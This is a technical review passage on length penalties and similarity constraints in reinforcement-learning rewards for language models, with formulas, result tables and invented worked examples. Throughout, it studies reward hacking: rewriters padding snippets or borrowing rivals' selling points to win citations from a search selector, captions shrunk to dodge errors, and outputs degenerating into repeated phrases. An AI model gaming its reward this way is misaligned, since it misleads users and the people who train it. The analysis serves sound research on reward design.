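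- penalty = 0, for lengths up to M − B
- penalty = (M − B − L) ÷ B, for lengths between M − B and M
- penalty = −1, for anything longer

In DAPO, the cap is 20,480 tokens and the buffer is 4,096, so the penalty begins at 16,384. A correct solution earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1. A correct solution of 18,432 tokens is halfway through the buffer, so it scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A correct solution that ends exactly at the cap scores 0, which is still better than the −1 for a short wrong one.

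When the DAPO team added the soft limit, its model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 38 to 41. On a different task, however, *VL Norm* (2025) reports that the soft limit led to the shortest responses of all the methods compared and held back both exploration and performance. *ReSPO* (2026) still uses the formula, with the penalty starting at 4,096 tokens and reaching its full value at the response limit.

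### Subtracted penalties that grow faster

A soft limit grows in a straight line. The audio-caption penalty of Hegde and colleagues is gentle at first and then steep. For a caption of length L that exceeds the expected length E:

new reward = old reward − α × (1 − E ÷ L) × (L − E)

The penalty is the square of the length in excess of E, divided by the total length and multiplied by α. The researchers set E to 13, and α to 0.4 for public recordings and 1.0 for the company's own. If the unit is words and α is 0.4, a 15-word caption loses 0.11 and a 20-word caption loses 0.98. The reward model's scores range from 0 to 1, so a 20-word caption can hardly ever outscore a shorter one.

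LinkedIn used a squared penalty with no free allowance. Behdin, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Large Language Models Serving Systems for Semantic Job Search*, trained a model to summarize job descriptions for the search ranker. Their reward was:

reward = −KL − w × (summary length ÷ original length)²

KL measures how much the ranker's output for a job changes when the summary replaces the full description, and w sets the strength of the length penalty. Cutting a 900-token description to 450 tokens raises the reward by 0.75w. Cutting a 90-token summary of the same description to 45 tokens raises it by only 0.0075w, so the penalty gives the model little incentive to delete the last few facts.

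### Multiplied penalties

Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectGPT-RL*, trained a model to list the emotions a person shows in a video. The accuracy score ignored synonyms, so an extra word could match the reference list and rarely lowered the score. The lists became long and redundant. The researchers then multiplied the score by a factor that shrinks when the prediction has more words (p) than the reference (r), and tried three versions of that factor.

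| Factor | Formula when p is greater than r | Factor for 6 words against 3 | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 ÷ (p − r + 1) | 0.25 | 67.60 |
| Medium | r ÷ p | 0.50 | 67.79 |
| Mild | log r ÷ log p | 0.61 | 68.05 |
| None | – | 1.00 | 68.39 |

If the six-word list has an accuracy of 0.8, its reward falls to 0.20, 0.40 or 0.49, depending on the penalty factor. All three factors stopped the overlong lists, but the strict one caused what the researchers call reward degradation. The small drop in test score may not be a real loss, because the test uses the same kind of accuracy score, so the unpenalized model gets credit for its extra guesses.

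The mildest formula has a flaw when the reference contains one word. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so any longer prediction earns nothing, which is a harsher penalty than the other formulas give.

An important advantage of multiplying the task reward by a length penalty, rather than subtracting the penalty, is that an output that fails at the task scores zero at any length, so the model can't earn anything just by being brief. CoRe also applied its two penalties for long search queries by multiplication.

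### Penalties relative to the group

A fixed target doesn't suit tasks that need answers of very different lengths. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, a paper presented at the ICML machine learning conference, instead compare each answer with the others in its GRPO group. Their method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling or GR³, uses:

new reward = reward ÷ (1 + α × length ÷ average length of the group)

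Suppose a group averages 1,000 tokens, α is 0.33, and two answers both have a reward of 0.8. After the penalty, the 1,000-token answer's reward is 0.60 and the 2,000-token answer's is 0.48. The longer answer would need an original reward of almost 1.0 to match the shorter one.

To choose α, the researchers use a short calibration run. For each group, they consider an imaginary answer with the group's highest reward and its average length, and check whether it would score at least the group's average after rescaling. They pick the largest α that passes this check in nearly every group, such as 99.9% of them.

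The table gives scores, with average length in tokens in brackets. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval both use AI judges to compare chat answers, but only the AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length.

| Test | Original model | Ordinary GRPO | GR³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 7B model | 52.4 (13,213) | 57.1 (11,079) | 60.1 (7,923) |
| MATH500, 7B model | 92.1 (3,994) | 92.1 (5,006) | 94.0 (1,764) |
| Arena-Hard, 4B model | 66.6 (1,139) | 85.8 (2,374) | 85.9 (1,377) |
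| AlpacaEval, 4B model | 40.1 (737) | 33.9 (1,993) | 44.1 (859) |
| Arena-Hard, 8B model | 77.2 (1,171) | 90.6 (2,343) | 92.8 (1,178) |
| AlpacaEval, 8B model | 50.2 (778) | 53.5 (1,670) | 55.8 (765) |

For the chat models, α was 0.00133, so an answer twice as long as average loses about 0.1% more of its reward than an average one. Such a small penalty probably works because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which magnifies small differences when the answers are about equally good. Smirnov's snippet rewriter uses Dr. GRPO, which leaves out that division, so it would need a larger penalty for the same effect.

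Li and colleagues also tried adding a length term to the reward instead of multiplying the reward by one. At every weight they tested, the model quickly shortened its answers and its performance fell sharply. They argue that this happens because an added term rewards brevity even when the answer is bad. The result may not apply to soft limits, which stop rewarding further cuts once the text is below a threshold. GR³'s own length factor, by contrast, keeps rising as an answer gets shorter relative to its group.

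Relative penalties have a drawback for search snippets. A group of eight 60-word versions gets the same factor as a group of eight 30-word versions, because the penalty compares lengths only within a group. A search engine's length limit is absolute, so a rewriter trained with GR³ would still need a separate limit.

Other developers have used the same idea. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a released model whose preference training included a bonus for responses that were short relative to others in their group, with separate weights for the reasoning and the answer. Most of the growth in length had been in the reasoning, which the judge never saw.

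### Smirnov's three trials

Smirnov tried three ways of combining the citation reward with the length score, which falls from 1 to 0 as a rewrite outgrows the original snippet:

- Adding the length score with a weight of 0.2 gave the best run.
- Adding it with no weighting, which amounts to a weight of 1, produced no improvement in the training reward.
- Training on citations alone for a while, and then adding the unweighted length score, did produce an improvement.

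Smirnov concludes that the unweighted sum kept the rewriter from finding better snippets by trying different ones. Smirnov names no other weights, so 0.2 may not be the best value.

The rewards for individual snippets show why the weight had such an effect. In this example, a 30-word rewrite has a length score of 1 and a 60-word rewrite has a score of 0. The last column is the citation reward multiplied by 30 ÷ length, with nothing added.

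| Rewrite | Citation reward only | Weight 0.2 | Weight 1 | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited, 30 words | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Cited, 60 words | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Not cited, 30 words | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Not cited, 60 words | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At a weight of 0.2, a long rewrite that wins a citation scores 1.0, and an unchanged snippet that isn't cited scores 0.2. At a weight of 1, both score 1.0, so leaving the snippet unchanged earns as much as padding it to win a citation.

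In the earlier group of eight, the selector cites two 60-word versions and does not cite six 30-word versions. A length-penalty weight of 0.2 shrinks the Dr. GRPO advantages from +0.75 and −0.25 to +0.60 and −0.20, so training still favors the cited versions. At a weight of 1, all eight versions score the same and the rewriter gets no training signal. DAPO avoids this tie because its largest length penalty is half the gap between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer.

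### A break-even rule for padding

Smirnov gives no rule for choosing the weight, but the reward formula implies one. The following analysis is new and not taken from Smirnov's paper. If w is the weight of the length score, padding raises the expected reward when:

gain in citation probability > w × loss in length score

At a weight of 0.2, a rewrite that loses its whole length score must gain more than 20 percentage points in citation probability to increase its reward. At a weight of 1, it would need more than 100 points, which is impossible. But a weight of 0.2 still rewards padding that adds more than 20 points, and less padding needs a smaller gain. In the example, a 45-word rewrite loses half its length score, so a gain of more than 10 points is enough.

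Gains of that size are plausible. In the earlier example of seven equal snippets, a one-point increase in one snippet's score raised its chance of citation from 43% to 73%. If padding caused that increase, it would raise the total reward at any weight below 0.3. Once a rewrite has lost its whole length score, further padding brings no further penalty unless there is also a length cap.

The rule doesn't fully explain why training failed at a weight of 1, because a cited 30-word rewrite would have scored 2.0, the highest reward available. The rewriter has to produce such rewrites before it can learn from them, and variation in the length score can obscure the reward for citation. If a snippet has a 5% chance of citation and the length scores of its rewrites are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard deviation is about 0.22 for the citation reward and 0.29 for the length score. At a weight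 of 1, most of the variation in reward would therefore come from length. At 0.2, the standard deviation of the length part falls to 0.06, and most of the variation would come from citations.

The same reasoning may explain why the length score worked when it was added later. By then the rewriter could already win citations, so a typical group would contain cited versions of different lengths, and the length score could favor the shorter ones. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) reports a similar timing effect. A length penalty made a model accurate and brief when the researchers applied it after 50,000 steps of pre-training, but training failed when they applied it after 5,000. The less-trained model had not yet learned to produce correct answers of medium length.

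A site owner could apply the rule before training by measuring the selector's length bias. The owner would add empty phrases to a sample of snippets and count the change in citations. This would estimate the gain from padding, and so the smallest penalty weight that outweighs that gain. If that weight is high enough to stop the rewriter from learning, the owner could use the delayed or multiplied version of the penalty instead.

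### Penalties that stop a model from learning

*DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studied the simplest length penalty, which gives zero reward to any answer over a fixed limit. Early in training, on nearly half of the problems, all 16 of the model's answers scored zero, mainly because they were too long. The model learned nothing from those problems, so its training concentrated on easy ones that it could already solve briefly.

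The NVIDIA team kept the penalty and changed the rest of the training method. It skipped groups in which every answer got the same reward, compared rewards across a whole batch, and allowed larger increases in the probability of unlikely words. Answers became more than 70% shorter with no loss of accuracy in its tests, and the team concluded that the training method matters more than the formula for the penalty. Li and colleagues got a more mixed result when they tested the released 7-billion-parameter model. It scored lower than the model it started from on AIME 2024 (49.5 versus 52.4) but higher on the easier MATH500 problems (93.2 versus 92.1).

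Even a very weak penalty can discourage good outputs. Li and colleagues prove that when every answer in a GRPO group earns the highest reward but the lengths differ, at least one longer-than-average answer receives a negative advantage, however small α is. They leave such groups out of training. For a snippet rewriter this effect could be useful, because a group in which the selector cites all eight versions is a good opportunity to train for brevity.

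### Text that grows up to the limit

When a penalty applies only above a set length, that length can become the norm. In the DLER experiment, answers first became much shorter, then grew until they used the full length allowed without penalty. That is reasonable for mathematics, where extra steps can lead to a correct answer. A snippet rewriter would have the same incentive to use the full length, but by adding padding, if the selector favored longer snippets.

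A soft limit does nothing to discourage added length within the allowance. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025) compares several length rewards and calls this a plateau, where every permitted length earns the same score. CoRe had the same weakness, since its length penalty didn't apply to hedges shorter than 25 tokens.

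A sudden penalty at the edge makes the last permitted word especially attractive. Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities*, trained a model to simplify sentences. The model often failed to stop writing, and the extra text often raised its score because it was more likely to contain words from the reference. The researchers allowed five words more than the reference at no cost. Beyond that, they multiplied the reward by:

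e^(−4 × excess words ÷ words in the reference)

If the reference has 20 words, a 25-word output keeps its full reward and a 26-word output keeps only 30% of it. The penalty stopped the runaway text, and the share of outputs that triggered it fell from almost 50% to between 0% and 5%. That share doesn't measure how many outputs used most of the five extra words allowed without penalty.

The suitable allowance also depends on the task. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that transcribes document pages. Its length penalty starts at 1.3 times the length of the reference or at 250 characters more than the reference, whichever is greater. The transcription of a 3,000-character page can therefore be 30% too long without a penalty, and the transcription of a 200-character snippet can reach 450 characters, more than twice the length of the reference.

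### Text that becomes too short

A model can also exploit a reward by writing less. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models at Meta to decide whether posts broke the company's rules. When the reward depended on the final decision, the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, even without a length penalty. The explanations appeared more factual, but mainly because they contained fewer statements that could be wrong.

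The Meta team then rewarded explanations whose length fell within a target range. F1 for the moderation decisions rose from 0.47 to 0.54 for one model and stayed at 0.49 for another. The uncertainty intervals for the first model overlap, so it is unclear whether the length target alone helped.

An upper limit on length doesn't stop a model from writing too little. *BalCapRL* (2026) trained a model to describe images and found that it wrote very short captions to avoid mistakes. An upper limit on caption length did not stop this, but a lower limit of half the reference length did.

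Relative penalties can cause the same problem on easy tasks. Li and colleagues tested an earlier method that measures each answer's distance from the group's average length in standard deviations. On easy problems the answers have nearly equal lengths, so the standard deviation is tiny and even one extra token can bring a noticeable penalty. With the stronger of two settings, the model's score on MATH500 fell to 60.5, compared with 87.2 for ordinary GRPO. The method shortened answers most where there was least to cut, and answers to the harder AIME problems still averaged more than 10,000 tokens.

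A penalty for short text can give an empty output a higher reward than half a page, so the OCRia-1 team decided against one. Their report doesn't explain how this happens, but it describes a similar problem with tables. If only unfinished tables were penalized, a model would lose less reward by omitting a table than by transcribing part of it. Instead, the team multiplies the credit for correct content by a factor that falls to 0.3 for very short outputs. Half a page then keeps some of its credit, while an empty page earns none because it has no correct content.

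Penalties that treat long and short text alike can also be too kind to an empty output. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) uses the following length reward, after early trials in which summaries reached five times the target:

length reward = e^(−difference from target ÷ target)

With a target of 100 tokens, summaries of 50 and 150 tokens both get a length reward of 0.61. An empty summary gets 0.37, more than the 0.14 for a 300-token summary. The empty summary would do badly on the rest of the reward, which covers content.

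### Useful facts lost with the filler

A length penalty depends only on word count, so only the rest of the reward can protect useful facts. LinkedIn's job summaries show how much the rest of the reward can help. When Behdin and colleagues asked an untrained model to summarize each job description, length fell by 52% and ranking quality by 2.5%. Asking for key phrases that job seekers might search for cut length by 61% and quality by only 1.5%. The model trained with the combined reward shortened descriptions more than tenfold and lowered quality by about 2%. Leaving the descriptions out entirely lowered quality by 9%.

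The trained summaries were therefore the shortest, but they lost less ranking quality than the simple prompt's summaries because the reward measured whether the ranker's judgment had changed. This reward protects only the facts the ranker uses, so a summary could omit a detail that matters to an applicant without affecting the reward if the ranker doesn't use it.

A hard cap is cruder still, because it removes whatever comes last. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes an AI agent that kept a running summary of facts about a user. After eight sessions, the user's favorite skincare brand appeared at word 136 of 340. By session 30, it had moved to word 1,164 of 1,255. The summary then exceeded its word limit, the program cut off the end, and the brand was gone by session 35.

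Smirnov's gift-card example shows a smaller loss in a snippet. The original Walmart snippet had 25 words and mentioned a $40 pack of four $10 cards. The trained rewriter's two printed versions have 27 and 22 words, and the selector cited both, so the rewriter could get its snippet cited without padding it. But both versions drop the $40 price and Walmart's name and add details from competing snippets, such as in-store pick-up, which came from Best Buy. As a result, they no longer describe the same page.

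### Comparing scores at matched length

Comparing the quality of the trained and original models' outputs at similar lengths is a better test of a length penalty than looking at average length or raw score. Singhal and colleagues made this kind of comparison for chat models by grouping outputs by length. Average length can fall while the text gets worse, and a higher raw score can be misleading if the scorer has a length bias.

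Li and colleagues' results for the 4-billion-parameter chat model show why scores need to be corrected for length. Ordinary GRPO doubled the length of the model's answers and raised its uncorrected Arena-Hard score from 66.6 to 85.8, but lowered its length-corrected AlpacaEval score from 40.1 to 33.9. GR³ raised both scores. The two tests use different questions, so length may not explain all of the difference. For the 8-billion-parameter model, ordinary GRPO also raised the corrected score, so not all of its gain came from longer answers.

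Correcting for length also seems to make AI judges agree more closely with people. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a study that compared AlpacaEval with a large public ranking based on human votes. The correction raised the correlation between the two from 0.94 to 0.98.

The same kind of test has since cast doubt on GR³. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter model on Arena-Hard's hard prompts, with scores corrected for length. The model scored 16.60 when trained on quality alone and 14.07 when trained with GR³, so the penalty reduced quality in this test. The paper proposes a competing method, which scored 17.30, and may not have used the best settings for GR³. Still, the result conflicts with Li and colleagues' claim that GR³ shortens text without a loss of capability.

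Another option is to ask every model for the same length. *DRBench Pro* (2026) did this with research reports, setting a target of 1,200 words for 24 cases. The reports still differed in how much they covered, but some models changed places in the ranking. Some models tended to exceed the target, while another fell short. A fixed length also tests how well a model can condense its material, which is a different skill from finding it.

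For Smirnov's experiment, the test would compare original and rewritten snippets for the same queries, using only pairs whose lengths differ by at most a few words. If the rewrites were still cited more often, the rewriter would have learned something besides padding. Smirnov does not report the test snippets' lengths or citation rates by length, so the gift-card rewrites are the only printed examples that allow even a rough comparison.

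## How similarity constraints and length penalties work together

Smirnov's gift-card rewrites were about as long as the original snippet but no longer described the same page. A length penalty can't prevent this. A similarity constraint discourages it by rewarding a rewrite for staying close in meaning to the original, but does little to prevent padding, because extra text on the same subject hardly changes the meaning as a computer measures it. A reward with only one of these constraints is therefore easy to cheat.

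### Measuring whether a rewrite keeps its meaning

The quickest method compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that dense retrievers also use. An embedding model turns the original into a list a and the rewrite into a list b, and the program calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (a₁ × b₁ + a₂ × b₂ + …) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in a. If a is (3, 4) and b is (4, 3), the similarity is 24 ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same. Two embeddings that point in the same direction score 1, and two at right angles score 0. Smirnov compared snippets this way with the embedding model e5-small.

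Few pairs of real texts score near 0, and the typical score depends on the model. In *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the average similarity between sentences from the same collection, either scientific papers or *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The average was about 0.2 with all-mpnet, 0.4 with bge-large and 0.8 with e5-large. A score of 0.80 can therefore mean a loose paraphrase in one model and two unconnected sentences in another. If e5-small behaves like e5-large, nearly all of Smirnov's rewrites would have scored between 0.8 and 1. A similarity term with a weight of 0.5 could then change the reward by only about 0.1.

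A slower method checks which facts from the original page remain in the rewrite. AutoGEO, the page-rewriting system in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, uses GPT-4o-mini to list the original page's key points, then to work out what share of them the rewrite supports and what share it contradicts. The paper describes the reward as the sum of these shares. Taken literally, that would reward contradictions, so the contradicted share is presumably subtracted.

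Suppose a checker found three key points in Walmart's gift-card snippet: Walmart sells Starbucks cards, one product is a pack of four $10 cards, and the pack costs $40. Both of Smirnov's printed rewrites mention four $10 cards but not Walmart or the $40 price, so each would keep one point out of three. The key-point method shows what each rewrite lost. It suits full pages better than snippets, though, because with only three points the score can take only four values, so many rewrites in a group would tie.

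### Why padding passes a similarity check

Many embedding models work roughly by averaging the meanings of a text's parts. Gao and colleagues prove a formula for how far such an average moves away from the individual sentences. In the simplest case, every pair of sentences in a text has the same similarity c. The similarity between a text of k sentences and any one of them is then:

similarity to the whole text = √((1 + (k − 1) × c) ÷ k)

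The table applies this formula to a one-sentence snippet. On-topic padding has a similarity of 0.8 to the original sentence, and off-topic padding 0.2.

| Sentences added | Similarity with on-topic padding | Similarity with off-topic padding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| 9 | 0.91 | 0.53 |

The similarity never falls below √0.8, or about 0.89, however many on-topic sentences the rewriter adds. A rule that rejected rewrites with a similarity below 0.85 would accept a snippet ten times too long.

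Real models process the whole text at once instead of averaging sentence embeddings, so the formula is an approximation. Gao and colleagues tested it by joining ten sentences from scientific papers into one text and embedding the result with bge-large. The more the sentences differed from one another, the further the whole text was from each of them, with a rank correlation of 0.88. The general pattern therefore holds, but the formula's exact figures may be inaccurate for real models.

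Length can also raise similarity scores by itself. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. They measured the average similarity between different comments at each length.

| Embedding model | First 10 words | First 150 words |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.904 | 0.968 |
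| BGE | 0.452 | 0.612 |

A third model, mpnet, stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 at every length, with no steady trend. BGE and mpnet were both trained to compare sentences, so that kind of training doesn't always prevent the effect.

Earlier researchers named this effect length-induced embedding collapse. According to Gao and colleagues, that work attributes the effect to the attention mechanism, which smooths out more of the fine differences in meaning as a text gets longer. Gao and colleagues argue that length is not the root cause and that embeddings crowd together mainly when a text mixes different subjects. The disagreement matters less for a snippet rewriter, because on-topic padding keeps its similarity under Gao and colleagues' account and may gain some under the earlier one.

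Liu and Shu lengthened both texts in every pair, whereas a rewriter lengthens only one. *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics* (2023) comes closer, describing an attack that raises similarity by repeating only one text of a pair. In its main example, repeating both questions, "what is NLP?" and "what is computer vision?", raised their similarity from 0.06 to 0.42. None of these experiments used e5-small, so the size of the effect in Smirnov's setup is unknown. A site owner could measure it before training by padding a few snippets and checking whether their similarity to the originals falls.

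A key-point check is even easier to game by padding. Extra sentences can't remove a point the rewrite already supports, so a page that keeps every point and adds 500 words of praise gets a full score. The same weakness led the Alibaba team's critique model to list every possible criticism when its reward measured only recall.

### The right length with the wrong content

The rewriter that produced the gift-card examples had no similarity term in its reward, and the phrases it borrowed can be traced to specific competing snippets. The claim that the cards work at most Starbucks locations matches an Amazon snippet. The warning that they have no value until activation and the idea of giving them to lucky people both match a snippet from Brookshire's, a grocery chain. The mention of delivery and in-store pick-up matches Best Buy's snippet.

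Some of these details may also be true of Walmart's cards. A Starbucks card works in the same places whoever sells it, and Walmart may offer in-store pick-up. But these details aren't in Walmart's snippet, and the rewriter had no access to the page. In a very small test, Smirnov also found that text planted in a rival snippet could carry over into the rewrite.

A cosine check might not catch this kind of borrowing, because all the snippets on a results list are about nearly the same thing. A key-point check would detect the missing price but not the added pick-up offer. To catch additions, the program would also have to measure what share of the rewrite's claims the original supports. It should use the full page for this comparison, not the old snippet, so that it doesn't penalize a rewriter for adding a true and useful fact from the page, such as a price.

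AutoGEO's paper contains a similar example, even though the reward included key points. The original paragraph has 67 words and introduces a list of topics for five-minute speeches about euthanasia. The trained model's version has 69 words. It defines euthanasia and outlines the ethical debate but no longer mentions speeches, though the rest of the page may still have mentioned them. For a student who needs a speech topic, the new paragraph describes a different page. A length penalty would not have prevented this change because the two versions are almost the same length.

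When Smirnov added a similarity term to the reward, the training reward rose more slowly. Smirnov noted that the term could matter in practical use but treated it as optional and dropped it to speed up the experiments. The paper doesn't give the term's weight, a training curve or sample rewrites for that trial. One would expect slower progress if some citations depended on borrowed details, because the similarity term reduces the reward for borrowing. The trial doesn't rule out that faithful rewrites can win citations.

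### Four rewrites and their rewards

An invented example shows how the constraints interact. The padded rewrite repeats the original's message with a lot of added praise. The borrowed one has the right length but takes selling points from rivals. The faithful one also has the right length and presents the page's own facts more clearly. The reward is:

reward = cited + 0.2 × length score + 0.5 × similarity

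The length score is 1 for a rewrite about as long as the original and 0 for one that is much longer. The example assumes an embedding model with a wide range of scores, since a similarity of 0.80 would mean very little with e5-large.

| Rewrite | Cited | Length score | Similarity | Reward with length term only | Reward with similarity term only | Reward with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.000 | 1.475 | 1.475 |
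| Borrowed | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.200 | 1.400 | 1.600 |
| Unchanged | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| Faithful | 1 | 1 | 0.93 | 1.200 | 1.465 | 1.665 |

The faithful rewrite scores highest only when the reward includes both the length and similarity terms. With only the length term, it ties with the borrowed rewrite, so training doesn't favor it over the borrowed one. With only the similarity term, the padded rewrite scores highest by 0.01, because adding praise changes the embedding slightly less than rewording does.

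As long as the selector always cites all three changed versions, the faithful rewrite has the highest reward across a wide range of weights. The padded rewrite has the highest reward only if the length weight is less than 2% of the similarity weight. The unchanged snippet does only if the similarity weight is above about 14, because keeping the original wording then adds more reward than a citation.

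The weights matter much more when cheating gets more citations. Suppose the selector cites the padded and borrowed versions 70% of the time, the faithful version 50% of the time and the unchanged snippet 20% of the time. The table shows the average reward for four pairs of weights.

| Length weight | Similarity weight | Padded | Borrowed | Unchanged | Faithful | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
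| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.175 | 1.300 | 0.900 | 1.165 | Borrowed |
| 0.2 | 2 | 2.600 | 2.500 | 2.400 | 2.560 | Padded |
| 0.3 | 2 | 2.600 | 2.600 | 2.500 | 2.660 | Faithful |
| 0.3 | 5 | 5.450 | 5.000 | 5.500 | 5.450 | Unchanged |

At the original weights, borrowing increases the reward because 20 extra points of citation probability are worth more than the similarity it loses. Raising the similarity weight to 2 removes that incentive but makes padding the best choice. Under the break-even rule, a length weight of 0.2 only just cancels a 20-point gain, so the padded version still scores highest because its similarity is slightly higher. Raising the length weight to 0.3 gives the faithful rewrite the highest score. If the similarity weight then rises to 5, the rewriter does best by changing nothing.

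Sometimes no pair of weights makes the faithful version score highest. If the selector already cited the unchanged snippet 40% of the time, the borrowed version would beat the faithful one at any similarity weight below 1.54, and the unchanged snippet would beat the faithful one at any weight above 1.43. Changing the length weight wouldn't help, because all three versions have the same length score. The owner would need a measure of faithfulness that separates the borrowed and faithful versions by more than 0.13.

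### Graded similarity and thresholds

A graded similarity reward increases with similarity to the original, so an exact copy always scores highest, while a threshold gives the same reward to every rewrite that is similar enough. Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, tried both while training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to rewrite English texts so that translation programs would make more mistakes. They did this to create harder tests for those programs.

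In one paper, researchers found that a graded similarity reward encouraged the model to make only minimal edits and caused its output to collapse into repetitive phrases earlier in training. They replaced it with a threshold reward, which gives a rewrite +0.5 if its cosine similarity to the original is at least 0.70 and −0.5 otherwise. The paper gives no figures for the graded version, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

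The copying probably results from how GRPO compares rewrites within a group. Early in training, most rewrites in a group are about equally hard to translate, so much of the difference in their rewards comes from a graded similarity reward, which favors the version that changed least. A similarity threshold gives all acceptable versions the same score, so it doesn't push the model toward copying.

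The same thing may have slowed Smirnov's rewriter. When the selector cites none of the versions in a group, a graded similarity term still trains the rewriter to leave the snippet unchanged. This effect would have been weaker with Smirnov's Dr. GRPO than with standard GRPO.

The similarity threshold also needs a sensible setting. Suppose the four invented rewrites get +0.5 for meeting the threshold and −0.5 for missing it, with a length weight of 0.2 and every changed version cited. At a threshold of 0.70, all four pass, and the borrowed and faithful versions tie at 1.7. At 0.85, the borrowed version drops to 0.7 and the faithful one scores highest. At 0.94, the faithful version also fails, and the padded one scores highest with 1.5.

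Zogaj and colleagues also rewarded rewrites for matching the original's length. The full reward was:

reward = 1.0 × translation difficulty + 0.4 × length + 0.8 × similarity + 0.5 × acceptability + 0.2 × grammar

The length score is highest when the rewrite has as many words as the original, and drops to −2 if the rewrite is less than half or more than twice as long. The acceptability score comes from a model that rates whether a sentence is well formed, and the grammar score depends on how many errors a grammar checker finds.

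The best model's rewrites were on average 3% shorter than the originals on the texts used for training and 2% longer on texts it had not seen. The untrained model received the same instructions, including a request to keep the length roughly similar, but its rewrites were 33% longer on the training texts and 51% longer on the unseen ones. On the training texts, the best model learned its task without writing more, lowering an automatic score for translation quality from 0.63 to 0.48.

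One printed example shows why length and similarity need separate checks. The original is a 15-word sentence mocking a celebrity for trying to sell luxury to ordinary people. The untrained model's 37-word rewrite keeps the idea but adds a claim that the public is increasingly skeptical. The trained model's 17-word rewrite accuses the celebrity of slumming it with ordinary people, which is a different complaint. The researchers don't give similarity scores for these sentences. They did not treat faithfulness as a separate goal, and their raters did not judge whether the rewrites preserved the original meaning.

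The combination also stopped working when training continued. The researchers chose the model from step 2,000. After that step, the texts became much longer and less natural, even as most translation scores kept improving. By step 3,500, the most common word pair was "high high", which appeared 1,965 times.

The sizes of the penalties may help explain this. A rewrite that fails the similarity threshold scores 0.8 lower than one that passes, and a rewrite more than twice the original length loses 0.8 no matter how long it gets. The reward for translation difficulty can reach 2, so a text that is hard enough to translate could break one of the limits and still gain more reward than it loses.

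### Similarity rewards without a length term

AutoGEO's reward has no length term. It puts the key-point score, the visibility score and the score for following the writing rules on the same scale, then adds them. One of the 15 rules for research questions is to use clear and concise language. Others are to cover the topic comprehensively, explain causes, give specific evidence and present several viewpoints, all of which tend to make a page longer.

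The rewritten page's credited share of the answer was 37.50% with the complete reward and 36.53% without the key-point score. Preserving the original's content therefore did not reduce visibility in this experiment, in contrast to Smirnov's slower training. The difference is too small to show that preserving content helped, especially as the paper gives no margin of error.

The comparison also gives little evidence of how well the key-point score protects a page's content. When the researchers removed the score, they measured only visibility, not how many key points the rewrites kept. The model had also learned to preserve content before reinforcement learning began, because its warm-up examples included only rewrites that kept more than 80% of the original's key points, contradicted none and increased visibility. A KL term then kept the model close to what it had learned. Smirnov's rewriter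 had neither the filtered warm-up nor the KL term.

The paper does not report the length of AutoGEO's rewrites, so we don't know whether they got longer. It does show that answers based on the rewritten pages were about as good as before. On research questions, the answers covered 40.33% of the expected points both with and without the trained model's rewrites. But a page can get longer or lose its own message without making an answer worse.

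In *Rewrite-to-Rank*, Ho, Singh and colleagues (2025) also left out a length term when they trained a model to rewrite advertisements. Their reward has three equally weighted parts, all based on cosine similarity. It increases when the new ad matches a search query better than the old one did, when it matches the query better than three competing ads do on average, and when it stays similar to the old ad.

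The weights are less equal than they look. The old ad and the competitors don't change during training, so their scores act as constants. Apart from those constants, the reward is:

reward = 2 × similarity to the query + similarity to the old ad

Matching the query therefore counts twice as much as staying faithful. The same calculation shows that only the sum of the first two weights matters, so some of the six weightings the researchers tested are the same reward. The table gives their results for the top five ads, with prompts that contained instructions but no examples. The ranking score is the average of 1 divided by the ad's position, and inclusion is how often a language model used the ad in its answer.

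| Weights for improvement, rivals and faithfulness | Share for faithfulness | Change in ranking score | Change in inclusion, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 : 60 : 10 | 10% | +0.0066 | +2.67 |
| 45 : 35 : 20 | 20% | −0.0047 | +2.94 |
| 35 : 45 : 20 | 20% | +0.0058 | +2.76 |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 33% | +0.0072 | +2.79 |
| 45 : 20 : 35 | 35% | +0.0045 | +2.56 |
| 20 : 45 : 35 | 35% | +0.0036 | +2.68 |

The rows with a 20% share should give the same result, apart from chance. Their ranking scores differ by 0.0105, which is more than the largest improvement in the table. Inclusion also varies by chance. When the researchers tested unchanged ads twice, it changed by −0.56 to +0.63 points, depending on how many ads the language model received. The table therefore can't show whether a stronger similarity term helps or hurts.

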